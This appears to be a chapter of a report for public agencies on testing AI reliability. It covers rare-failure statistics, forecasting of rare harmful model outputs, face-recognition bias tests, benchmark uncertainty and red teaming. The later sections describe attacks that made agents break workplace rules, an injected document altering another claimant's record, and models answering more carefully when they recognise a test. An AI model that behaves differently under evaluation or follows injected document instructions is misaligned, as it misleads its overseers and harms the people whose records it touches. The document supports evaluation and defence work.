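After the program has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, this observer should therefore put the chance of a failure in the next 1,000 hours at one half. To give the program the same chance of running for a billion hours without a failure, the observer would first have to watch it do so for a billion hours, which is more than 114,000 years.

Testing many copies at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not by enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. They calculated that with 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

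Fixing bugs as they appear makes a program better, but the remaining bugs take longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and they saw no way to become confident that it hadn't except another long run without failure. An agency has the same problem when a vendor updates a model, because the earlier clean results came from the old version.

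Butler and Finelli did find an exception. Very low failure rates become measurable if a system receives inputs slowly but a tester can run them quickly. For a system that gets one input a day, when each test takes a tenth of a second, they put the expected test time at 1.32 years, compared with more than a million years for a system that gets ten inputs a second. A government fraud model is closer to the slow system, because a computer can work through archived claims much faster than claimants send in new ones.

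Establishing the correct answer for each claim is the slow part. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their earlier paper and found that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt was now whether the test equipment and the method of judging the answers could be trusted. If investigators judge one claim in 1,000 wrongly, the office can't use their findings to establish an error rate of 1 in 10,000.

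Driverless cars show how much more testing is needed when a harm is rare. US drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test cars covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show that the injury rate was no higher.

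Those distances are only enough to show that the death rate is below a given limit. Kalra and Paddock found that to estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20 per cent, the cars would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years. An estimate that precise requires about 96 deaths, so safer cars would have to be tested for longer.

### Relying on earlier evidence and proof

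Engineers already have some confidence in a driverless car before it goes on the road. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a system-safety mailing list, argues that they should start from that confidence and calculate how much the test miles add. It adds that strong claims are still hard to prove, because confidence after a safe run depends heavily on confidence before it. In an extreme case given by Littlewood and Strigini, anyone who tests a system for 1,000 hours without failure and wants to claim an even chance that it will run a million hours without failure must essentially have believed that claim before testing.

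A vendor's track record is a common reason for believing that a new system will meet its reliability standard. Littlewood and Strigini use a formula in which a vendor that has succeeded in all *n* of its previous projects has an expected chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of succeeding in the next. Eight good systems out of eight would give the ninth a 90 per cent chance of meeting the standard, which is far too weak to support a claim about one error in 10,000. The formula also assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

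Mathematical proof can remove some cases from the test. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that sampling alone would take about 3 billion clean runs to show a failure rate of one in a billion. If a proof covers all but a fraction *w* of the inputs, the number of runs needed is multiplied by *w*. Suppose ordinary code provably prevents the fraud model from stopping payments on nine claims in ten. The office could then test only the remaining tenth, where 3,000 clean tests would give the same assurance as 30,000 across all claims. This relies on the proof being correct and on the real system behaving like the formal description the proof covers. Littlewood and Strigini considered the second condition the more fundamental problem.

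### Looking where failures are likely

An office can also spend more of its tests on difficult cases and then weight the results by how common those cases are. Suppose 2 per cent of claims have missing pages. The office tests 1,000 of these and 1,000 ordinary claims, and finds 50 errors in the difficult group and none in the ordinary one. The difficult claims have an error rate of 5 per cent, but because they are only 2 per cent of the caseload, they add 0.1 percentage points to the overall error rate. Finding no errors in 1,000 ordinary claims is still consistent with an error rate of up to 0.3 per cent among them, and since they make up almost the whole caseload, they account for most of the remaining uncertainty.

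Importance sampling applies the same idea to the outputs of a language model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the evaluator draws samples from a different distribution, in which the rare event is much more common. The evaluator then weights each result to correct for the change. If the altered model produces a certain harmful answer 1,000 times as often as the original, each such answer counts as one thousandth of an answer.

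The method works only if the altered model produces every important kind of failure that the original can. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that the estimate can collapse if the altered model rarely produces failures that matter in the original, even if it produces many others. Searching for dangerous inputs has a similar weakness. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which deals with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, such a search often finds no trigger for the rarest events and returns an estimate of zero. An agency could easily mistake that estimate for evidence that the system is safe.

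*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts many answers from the original model, without building a second sampling distribution. It periodically shifts the testing effort towards answers that seem to be heading for a failure, judging by signals inside the model. The paper reports more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling gives. The gain in efficiency depends on how well the signals predict failures, and an agency that can only query a vendor's service would not have access to them.

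### Extrapolating from small samples

Forecasting asks less of the test set, because it need not contain any failures at all. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a language model can answer the same request differently each time. It might refuse to explain how to make chlorine gas 999 times and explain it once. They estimate the probability *p* that each test request produces the forbidden answer, and convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that the highest scores follow a straight line:

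$$\log \frac{1}{n} = a\psi_n + b$$

Here ψ*ₙ* is the score that only one request in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to predict the score of the most dangerous request among a much larger number.

They used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, and 86 per cent of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true probability. They report 72 per cent for their wider set of experiments, which used test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests. The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous direction, 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, roughly a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very inaccurate.

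These results are promising for a developer deciding where to look next, but too imprecise for an agency that has to guarantee a particular error rate. The method needs fewer tests because it relies on the assumptions that the straight line continues beyond the data and that future requests come from the same source as the test requests. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, which made the models they tested, acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt. They checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, whereas models in public use receive billions of requests. Most of their misuse experiments also tracked one fixed sentence or keyword, so they missed other harmful answers.

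Work in 2026 has extended the approach without removing these assumptions. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts for unseen queries, but it used 30 per cent of its 7,725 queries to predict results for the other 70 per cent, a much smaller extrapolation than the hundredfold one above. The set consisted of 309 queries with 25 paraphrases each. If results for paraphrases of the same query had a correlation of 0.5, the full set would be only as informative as about 594 independent queries.

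*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) changes the AI agent instead of the forecasting method. It trains agents on pairs of small and large task samples, so that a forecast from the small sample comes closer to the worst case in the large one. One motive is safety, since importance sampling deliberately causes many failures during a test, and an agent's failures could do real damage. The training helps an agency only if its tasks resemble the ones the agent trained on.

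*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies certificates that put an upper limit on the probability that an agent will complete a many-step task within a set number of attempts. According to the paper, these certificates should not be treated as unconditional safety claims, because they depend on modelling assumptions that audits do not test. Changing those assumptions can substantially change how many attempts a certificate covers.

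Jones and colleagues suggest updating forecasts while a system is in use. Developers can then replace old test requests with current ones and check whether the line still fits. For a chatbot, a developer can check recorded answers for forbidden content. A benefits office would find this harder, because it often never learns whether the claims it did not investigate were honest.

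## Benchmarks and laboratory tests

Face recognition is the strongest case for laboratory testing. A tester who photographs volunteers knows which pictures show the same person, and can run thousands of comparisons by computer and count the mistakes. A benefits office, by contrast, may never find out whether a claim it didn't investigate was honest.

### How testers measure face recognition

A face recognition system gives a pair of photographs a similarity score and treats them as showing the same person if the score passes a threshold. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that pass the threshold, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of the same person that fall short. Raising the threshold lowers the first rate and raises the second, so a vendor who quotes only one of them reveals little about the system's accuracy.

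NIST has tested vendors' algorithms for years in its Face Recognition Vendor Test. In late 2019 it reported how error rates differed between demographic groups. The test used images of 8 million people from four data sets, according to *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*, published by the Security Industry Association, a trade body. Scientific American reported that many of the algorithms were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify a Black or East Asian face than a white one. NIST pointed out that two widely cited studies of bias had tested software that classifies faces as male or female, which is a different task from recognising a person.

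The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police tested their facial recognition algorithm with the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's national measurement institute. According to *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), they knew from NIST's work that the algorithm performed well, but wanted to know how it performed in police operations. NPL's Tony Mansfield told MPs that the system began to show a bias against Black people at low thresholds, though he believed the police did not use such settings, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met police use of facial recognition*.

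Police often search a whole database instead of comparing two photographs, and every extra photograph adds another chance of a false match. If any two strangers have a one-in-a-million chance of matching, a search of 180,000 photographs has about a 16 per cent chance of producing at least one false match. Testers therefore report how often a search finds the right person when that person is in the database, and how often it returns somebody when the person is not there, which is called the false positive identification rate.

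### The test of the police database

In December 2025 the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, published NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which tested the Cognitec algorithm that police use to search the Police National Database. The testers placed custody-style photographs of 401 volunteers from acting agencies and the Police Cadets among about 180,000 real custody photographs. They then searched for the volunteers with other pictures, including selfies and smartphone shots. They also ran 3,914 searches with the volunteer's own photograph removed from the database, so any face the system returned was a mistake.

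With no threshold, the algorithm put the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But a system with no threshold always returns somebody, even if the right person is not in the database. Setting one produced these results:

| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong face returned, all volunteers | Wrong face returned, Black women | Wrong face returned, white men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
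| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 8.4% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the rate was 2.7 per cent overall but 9.9 per cent for Black women, almost ten percentage points higher than for white men. By ethnic group, the rates were 5.5 per cent for Black volunteers, 4.0 per cent for Asian volunteers and 0.04 per cent for white volunteers. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so their rate is uncertain, with a plausible range of about 5 to 15 per cent, but even the bottom of that range is far above the rate for white volunteers.

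Raising the threshold to 0.90 removes the false matches but produces a different inequality. The system then finds 99 per cent of the Asian men who are in the database but only 83 per cent of the Black men. A missed match usually doesn't harm the person in the photograph, but it matters if police are trying to identify a missing person.

In a search of this kind, false matches mainly harm people whose custody photographs are in the database, since they may become suspects. NPL estimated who would be falsely matched if the mix of people in the search photographs followed police arrest figures. Black women make up about 1 per cent of arrests but would make up 9 per cent of the false matches at the top of the results at a threshold of 0.70. White men make up 69 per cent of arrests and would make up 29 per cent of these false matches. If police instead searched for equal numbers from each group,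 Black women's share would rise to 37 per cent. An agency therefore needs to know whom it searches for, as well as the algorithm's error rates, to predict who will be falsely matched.

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) does not give the threshold that police use, but it says that at this setting the algorithm returns a match in over 99 per cent of searches when the right person is in the database. On NPL's photographs, that implies a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. The Home Office also says that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every match, and that police must look for other evidence before acting on one. NPL tested only the algorithm, so its results do not show how many false matches the operators and officers catch.

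Police results may be worse than laboratory ones. NPL's photographs were generally good, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, whereas police often search with images from CCTV, doorbells and dashcams. Similarity scores change with image quality, and NPL warns that the threshold may need adjusting. The national database also holds about 19 million custody photographs, roughly 100 times as many as NPL used. If false matches grow in proportion to the size of the database, a laboratory rate of 0.2 per cent would become about one search in five. This is only a rough guide, because the real database has a different mix of people and false matches stop growing in proportion once the rate is high.

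Users may also prefer a less accurate setting. Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces complained because a more accurate version of the system produced fewer potential suspects, and that their lobbying succeeded. The Home Office says police forces and other law enforcement agencies run about 25,000 searches a month, yet the data protection regulator learned of the bias only about a week before it commented publicly, according to the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

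NPL's findings apply to version 5.5 of the Cognitec software, which police were using although the vendor had reached version 5.9. In Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, a Cognitec manager claimed that the upgrades had greatly reduced bias, which only a test of the newer version could confirm.

### A perfect score on 401 people

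The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm from another vendor, Idemia. NPL tested it on the same volunteers in *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025). On Idemia's scale, which differs from other vendors' scales, pairs of pictures of different people scored at most 3,051 and pairs of the same person scored at least 3,981, so the algorithm made no mistakes at any threshold from 3,052 to 3,981. NPL left out comparisons between one pair of identical twins, whose photographs scored about as high as two pictures of one person.

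This is a much better result than Cognitec's, but it doesn't show that the error rate is zero. By the rule of three, 3,914 searches without a false match would put the upper limit at about 0.08 per cent if the searches were independent. But they came from only 401 people, and someone who resembles a stranger in one photograph will probably do so in the next. If the rule is applied to people instead of searches, up to about 0.75 per cent of people could trigger a false match, and up to about 5 per cent of Black women.

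Differences between groups reappeared when NPL moved the threshold outside the gap. At a threshold of 7,727, for example, the algorithm found 97.4 per cent of Asian volunteers and 92.5 per cent of Black volunteers. The gap itself may shrink or disappear with poorer photographs or a larger database. According to a second Home Office *Summary* (2025), officials will choose the settings using NPL's results and other evidence, then monitor the system in use.

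### Live cameras and the length of a watchlist

Live face recognition compares people walking past a camera with a watchlist. NPL's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) tested the system on replayed video from five police deployments in 2022, when volunteers had walked through crowds in London and Cardiff. At a threshold of 55, which police have used in some deployments, the system recognised volunteers on the watchlist 89 per cent of the time.

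To measure false alerts, NPL took the volunteers off a watchlist of about 180,000 faces. The system gave seven false alerts in almost 4,000 passes, all for three people. Police watchlists are much shorter, and NPL expects false alerts to fall in proportion to length, to one in 5,700 passes with 18,000 faces on the list and one in 57,000 with 1,800. About 28,000 people passed the cameras during a seven-hour deployment at Piccadilly Circus in London. Crowds of that size would produce about five false alerts per deployment with 18,000 faces on the list, and an average of one every two deployments with 1,800.

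The length of the list can determine whether the system passes a fairness test. British police guidance suggests keeping false alerts below 1 in 1,000. With the threshold lowered to 50, the expected false alert rate for Black women is 2.7 in 1,000 for a list of 18,000 faces and 0.27 in 1,000 for a list of 1,800. NPL therefore classes the system as inequitable with the first list and equitable with the second, although the relative difference between groups is the same for both lists.

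NPL classes the system as equitable at the threshold of 55 because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. But only three people had false alerts, so almost no difference could have been significant, and NPL acknowledges that the number is too low to reveal one. This kind of standard is easier to pass with fewer volunteers. An agency that relies on such a result when buying a system should ask how large a difference the test could have detected.

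Conditions on the day made as much difference as the group a volunteer belonged to. The system recognised 84 per cent of volunteers on the watchlist in Oxford Street on 7 July, 91 per cent in the same street a week later and 93 per cent at Piccadilly Circus on 28 July. Part of this variation may reflect who took part each day. All five days were sunny, and the testers had told volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera, so the results offer little guidance on how well the system works in rain, after dark or when people are looking down.

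### Benchmarks for language models

Matching faces in a laboratory is close to the job that police want done. Most benchmarks for language models are less like an agency's work. As in an exam, the model answers a fixed set of questions, and a program compares its answers with a key. A high score in chemistry or logic is weak evidence that a model can summarise an asylum interview without leaving out the fact the case depends on.

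NIST published draft advice on such tests in January 2026, under the number AI 800-2. It covers only benchmarks that run automatically, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that these cannot meet every aim of an evaluation, though they can be useful to organisations short of time or expertise. The draft divides its advice into three stages:

- Evaluators first define what they want to find out and select benchmarks that fit.
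- They then design and run the test. This includes recording the settings, deciding how many times to ask each question and looking for bugs.
- Finally, they analyse the results, estimate the uncertainty, share details and data, and limit their claims to what the test supports.

All of the advice is voluntary, and some of it is less established than the rest. For example, the draft describes publishing transcripts and measuring worst-case behaviour as emerging practices. The most useful part for an agency may be the list of what it can request from a vendor.

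Comments on the draft closed on 31 March 2026, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version. Other bodies already refer to it. In July, Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), guidance from Singapore's AI safety institute, directed evaluators to AI 800-2 for advice on testing AI agents. In November NIST opened another draft for comment, on measuring how much help AI gives people, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term NIST now uses in some titles in place of AI.)

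### What the error bars cover

Two evaluators can give the same model the same score and still disagree about how certain that score is. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) explains this by distinguishing benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions of that kind that the test might have included. A benefits office usually needs to know generalised accuracy, because its claimants will ask questions that are not in the test.

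Suppose an office asks a model 200 questions about benefit rules. The model always answers 140 correctly, always gets 40 wrong and is right half the time on the other 20, so its accuracy averages 75 per cent. The only uncertainty about its accuracy on these 200 questions comes from its inconsistency on the last 20. To estimate its accuracy on benefit questions in general, the office must also allow for the chance that these 200 were unusually easy or hard.

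For *n* questions, each asked *k* times, the variance of the score is

$$\text{benchmark accuracy: } \frac{W}{nk} \qquad\qquad \text{generalised accuracy: } \frac{B}{n}+\frac{W}{nk}$$

Here *W* is the average variance in the model's results when it answers the same question repeatedly, and *B* is the variance between questions in its chance of being right. In the example, *W* is 0.025 and *B* is 0.1625. Taking the square root and multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 95 per cent margins:

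| Test | Margin for the questions asked | Margin for all such questions |
|---|---|---|
| 200 questions, once each | ±2.2 points | ±6.0 points |
| 200 questions, ten times each | ±0.7 points | ±5.6 points |
| 2,000 questions, once each | ±0.7 points | ±1.9 points |

The last two tests both require 2,000 answers, but the one with more questions gives the office a much better estimate of how the system will perform for future claimants. Repeating questions mainly makes the office more certain of how the system performs on those questions.

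Evaluators often calculate error bars by dividing the spread of all the results by the square root of *n*. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the paper, this gives valid error bars for generalised accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy. NIST also warns that two models may differ significantly on a benchmark but not on the wider population of questions. A vendor can then correctly claim that its product won the test, even though an agency has no good reason to expect better answers from that product.

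Keller and colleagues also try a method called a generalised linear mixed model, which estimates how capable each model is and how hard each question is at the same time. In a simple version,

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \text{capability of the model} - \text{difficulty of the question}$$

where *p* is the chance of a correct answer. They applied mixed models to 22 language models and three benchmarks. The accuracy estimates were similar to those from simpler methods, and in many cases the error bars were narrower. The extra precision depends on assumptions about the data, such as how difficulty varies across questions, which evaluators can check only in part.

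The difficulty estimates can also expose problems with a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard each question was for the models. The questions that are hard for people may differ from those that are hard for models, or the labels may be wrong. In either case, an agency shouldn't assume that a model that passes the "expert" questions can be trusted with the easy ones.

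The same analysis separates models that fail on particular questions from models that answer the same question differently each time. A group of models averaged about 83 per cent on two sets of tasks. In the set about simple tables of data, results varied more between questions but were steadier when a model was given the same question again. In the set about whether logical arguments were valid, models were less consistent on each question. A benefits office could deal with the first pattern by finding the difficult kind of question and sending it to a caseworker, but with the second it would struggle to know which answers to check.

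### Whether an agent succeeds every time

Inconsistency is more serious in an AI agent, which may issue a payment or delete a record before anyone notices the mistake. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue for measuring inconsistency separately from average accuracy. They tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, scored them on twelve metrics, and described their findings in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026).

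Agents with the same average accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. For example, two agents might each complete 70 per cent of 100 tasks, but the first always succeeds on the same 70, while the second has a 70 per cent chance on every task. If an evaluator runs each task five times, the first agent will succeed all five times on 70 tasks and the second on only about 17. Rabanser and colleagues used five runs per task for this reason.

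They use "reliability" broadly, to cover four properties:

- Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, takes similar steps and uses similar resources.
- Robustness is whether it copes with technical faults, changes in its surroundings and differently worded instructions.
- Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its actual success.
- Safety is how often it breaks set rules, and how much harm results.

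The agents often coped well with technical faults, such as a service that timed out, but a harmless rewording of the instructions could make them fail. An office that tests an agent only with requests written by its own staff could easily miss this weakness. Most agents also could not predict which tasks they would get wrong. This undermines the common safeguard of having a system handle the cases in which it has high confidence and refer the rest to a person.

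Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models became steadily more accurate between early 2024 and late 2025, but that an overall score for consistency, robustness and predictability improved only marginally. They call these findings preliminary because they used a limited set of benchmarks, and more capable models have appeared since. Results on each property would be more useful to an agency than the overall score, since the agency may care much more about how an agent responds to rewording than about how many steps it takes.

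The safety results came from a language model that checked records of the agents' actions for rule violations, such as unauthorised changes. On τ-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service, the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. The model had to quote its evidence, so a person can check its findings. But the model's mistakes still affect the results, so an agency would need to know how often it misses a violation.

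Researchers at Princeton University urged NIST to add these measures to the final version of AI 800-2. The draft mentions robustness and repeated trials, but treats the number of trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers also noted that 90 per cent accuracy may be good enough for an assistant whose work a person checks but too low for an agent that acts alone.

### Leaked questions, wrong answers and recognisable tests

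The text a language model learns from may include published test questions and their answers. If a model has seen 30 per cent of a test's questions and gets all of those right, but only 60 per cent of the rest, it will score 72 per cent. The extra 12 points come from memory and won't help with a new case. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of the AI company Scale argued that governments need their own tests because models learn the ones that are widely distributed. (CAISSI is the new name of CAISI.) Scale had just released a chemistry benchmark with held-out data, so it stood to benefit from the argument, but the problem affects any public test.

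A benchmark's answer key can also contain errors. If 5 per cent of its answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly will score 95 per cent, and a model can score 100 per cent only by repeating the errors. Researchers at Princeton University found errors in the answer key for τ-bench. These particularly distorted the predictability results, because an agent that is rightly confident in an answer looks overconfident when that answer is marked wrong. When the researchers used only tasks they had verified, predictability scores improved for almost every agent.

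Using a benchmark score to predict how a model will perform in real work assumes that it behaves the same way in both settings. Test questions are often tidier than real requests, and they may stand alone or offer a choice of answers. If a model detects these differences and answers more carefully than it would for a claimant, its score describes only how it behaves in tests. Repeating the benchmark would not reveal the problem, because the model could get the same score each time.

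### Sealed tests

One way to prevent test questions from leaking is to keep them secret. In July 2026 NIST (2026) announced the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen. Organisations with an unpublished data set can submit it with a task, and developers can submit models. NIST runs the tests in an isolated environment and plans to publish scores for each named model, with measures of uncertainty. It uses the same data and metrics for every model, so developers can't choose the conditions that suit them.

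The programme began with three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and results from one model, according to NIST's overview (2026). Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* reported that the first evaluations were due to start in August. NIST eventually wants hundreds of tasks and data sets.

Sealing the test data prevents a developer from training on it, but doesn't ensure that the test is relevant to an agency's work. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* page warns in its FAQ that results should not be expected to carry over to new data and tasks. A model that recognises events in video may still be poor at reading a scanned medical certificate.

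Secrecy also makes other faults harder to find. Outsiders could find the wrong answer keys in τ-bench because they could examine its tasks, but users of a sealed benchmark have to rely on NIST and the data provider to check the answers. A sealed question can still be recognizable as a test, and secrecy does not reduce the sampling uncertainty of a 200-question benchmark.

An agency could make the tests more relevant by supplying its own cases. NIST promises to protect submitted data as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material that is not secret, and says it will eventually handle operational data. For now, it is accepting very few new tests.

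## Red teaming and tests for misuse

Unlike a benchmark, which puts the same questions to every system, a red team changes its questions in response to the answers. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, defined red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) quotes the full definition. The testers use adversarial methods to look for harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen undesirable behaviour, limitations, and ways to misuse the system. The name comes from the US military, which by the 1960s used "red team" when modelling the Soviet Union's behaviour.

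Red teaming methods in NIST's online catalogue include attempts to extract confidential information, slow a system down or block access to it, and make it misuse the software tools it controls. The catalogue also lists a fairness test in which the evaluator repeats a request and changes only the demographic group, language or dialect.

### An exercise from start to finish

Suppose a benefits office wants to give caseworkers a language-model assistant that summarises claimants' documents, drafts letters and can change entries in a case file. Feffer and colleagues offer a list of questions for planning a red-teaming exercise. The office might work through them as follows (the figures are invented).

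The office first lists exactly what the testers will attack: the version of the model, its instructions, its filters and its access to case files. The list covers the whole assistant, not just the model, because an error does more damage if the assistant can edit records.

The office next writes a threat model, which describes who might cause harm, what they want and what they can do. One likely adversary is a claimant who wants money they are not entitled to and can only upload documents. Another is a caseworker with a valid login who is curious about a neighbour. The office also includes an honest claimant with badly scanned papers, because the order's definition covers flaws that harm people who are not attacking the system.

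The office recruits four security specialists, four caseworkers and four people who have claimed benefits. The specialists know how to break software, and the caseworkers know which mistakes a colleague would fail to notice. All twelve get two weeks with a copy of the system that contains made-up case files and has no connection to outside systems.

During those two weeks the testers make 1,500 attempts. They record every one, including the failures, so that others can later tell how hard they tried.

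Two people who took no part in the attacks then judge the outputs against rules that the office wrote in advance. They agree that 40 attempts succeeded and disagree about 15 more. Some of the disagreements are about whether a summary that omits the date of a hospital stay is "misleading", so the rule needs rewriting. The 40 successes come from nine faults.

The office ranks the faults by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could repeat them. A fault that lets one claimant's document change another claimant's record ranks at the top, even if it occurred only once, while a clumsy sentence in a letter ranks near the bottom.

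To repair the flaw, the vendor could train the model to ignore such documents. The office could also require a caseworker to confirm every change to a record, which would still offer some protection if the training failed.

Finally, the office retests the assistant. It repeats each of the 40 successful attempts many times, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. It also lets the testers try new variations, because a vendor that had only blocked the 40 original inputs would still pass the repeats. The office also runs ordinary cases to check that the repaired assistant does not refuse legitimate work.

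### Military medicine and a public competition

On 2 January 2025, the US Department of Defense announced the results of a large exercise on language models in military medicine (MeriTalk, *CDAO Identifies More Than 800 Medical AI Vulnerabilities*). The non-profit Humane Intelligence conducted the exercise (Nextgov, *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities*, 2025). More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three models in two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and answering questions as a medical advice chatbot (Fox, *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*). They found more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases.

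The choice of testers was a strength, since a clinician is much more likely than a software engineer to notice that a fluent summary has left out an allergy. But 800 findings from 200 people could reflect frequent failures or thorough testing, and several people may have reported the same fault. The department expected the exercise to produce benchmark data sets for judging future vendors and tools, according to CDO Magazine's *DoD Red-Teaming Pilot Identifies 800 AI Vulnerabilities in LLMs* (2025). That is a sensible use of the findings, because every later product can then be tested for the faults that clinicians found.

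*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper from the company Gray Swan AI and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, describes a public competition to attack AI agents in March and April 2025. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. Almost 2,000 participants competed for $171,800 in prizes. They tried to make the agents break the rules of their workplace, for example by disclosing another patient's medical records, and did not know which model they were attacking. An automated judge ruled on each submission, and participants could appeal to human experts.

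The participants attempted about 1.8 million attacks, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model broke its rules repeatedly, and an attack that worked on one model often worked on others. More capable models were not consistently harder to attack successfully. All of these models are now old, so the results are of little help in deciding which current product an agency should prefer.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks as a private benchmark and ran them against 19 models. With one try per target behaviour, the models broke between 20 and 60 per cent of the rules. With ten tries, most models broke nearly all of them. Because these attacks had already worked, the figures measure how often a well-prepared attacker would succeed, rather than a typical member of the public.

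### Why findings do not make a rate

In the invented exercise, the testers succeeded in 40 of 1,500 attempts, or 2.7 per cent, but the office can't conclude that the assistant will fail in 2.7 per cent of cases. The testers chose inputs they thought would cause trouble, whereas most claimants just upload a payslip. The testers also decided how often to repeat a fault after finding it. If one of them had made 60 more attempts with an input that always caused a fault, the rate would have risen to 6.4 per cent, although the assistant had not changed.

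Attackers' effort also varies between systems. The organisers of the public competition added OpenAI's o3 model late, and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* notes that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it. One possible reason is that participants had spent weeks practising on the other models.

Even the definition of the attack success rate can vary. Dividing the competition's 62,000 successes by its 1.8 million attempts gives about 3.4 per cent, but the paper reports an average of 12.7 per cent because it divides by user sessions instead. NIST's catalogue has two entries called "attack success rate", neither of which measures the share of forbidden requests that a chatbot answers. One is the percentage of altered inputs that a model misclassifies, and the other is the share of cases in which an adversary correctly links a person to an identity or a sensitive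 attribute.

The number of attempts matters most. If an attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose an evaluator has 100 forbidden requests. System A has a 1 per cent chance of answering each of them on any attempt. System B always answers one particular request and never answers the other 99. The evaluator counts a request as a success if any attempt at it works:

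| Attempts per request | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 1% |
| 392 | 98% | 1% |

The systems look equally safe with one attempt, but A looks 63 times worse with 100, even though B has a fault that anyone can exploit every time. An office that lets the public send unlimited requests should pay most attention to the rows with many attempts. The first row is closer to the situation of an office that locks an account after three refusals.

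The last row comes from a published comparison. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a study in which a new attack method had a success rate of 89 per cent and an older one 31 per cent against the same model. The study had generated 392 answers per request for the new method and kept the most promising one, but had generated only one answer per request for the older method. The gap may therefore reflect the number of tries more than the quality of the method. In their own experiment, Chouldechova and colleagues asked one model 160 forbidden questions 50 times each, without disguise. At least one attempt worked for 83 per cent of the questions. In an earlier study, the best of 17 specialised methods had scored 88 per cent on that model, though with a different judge.

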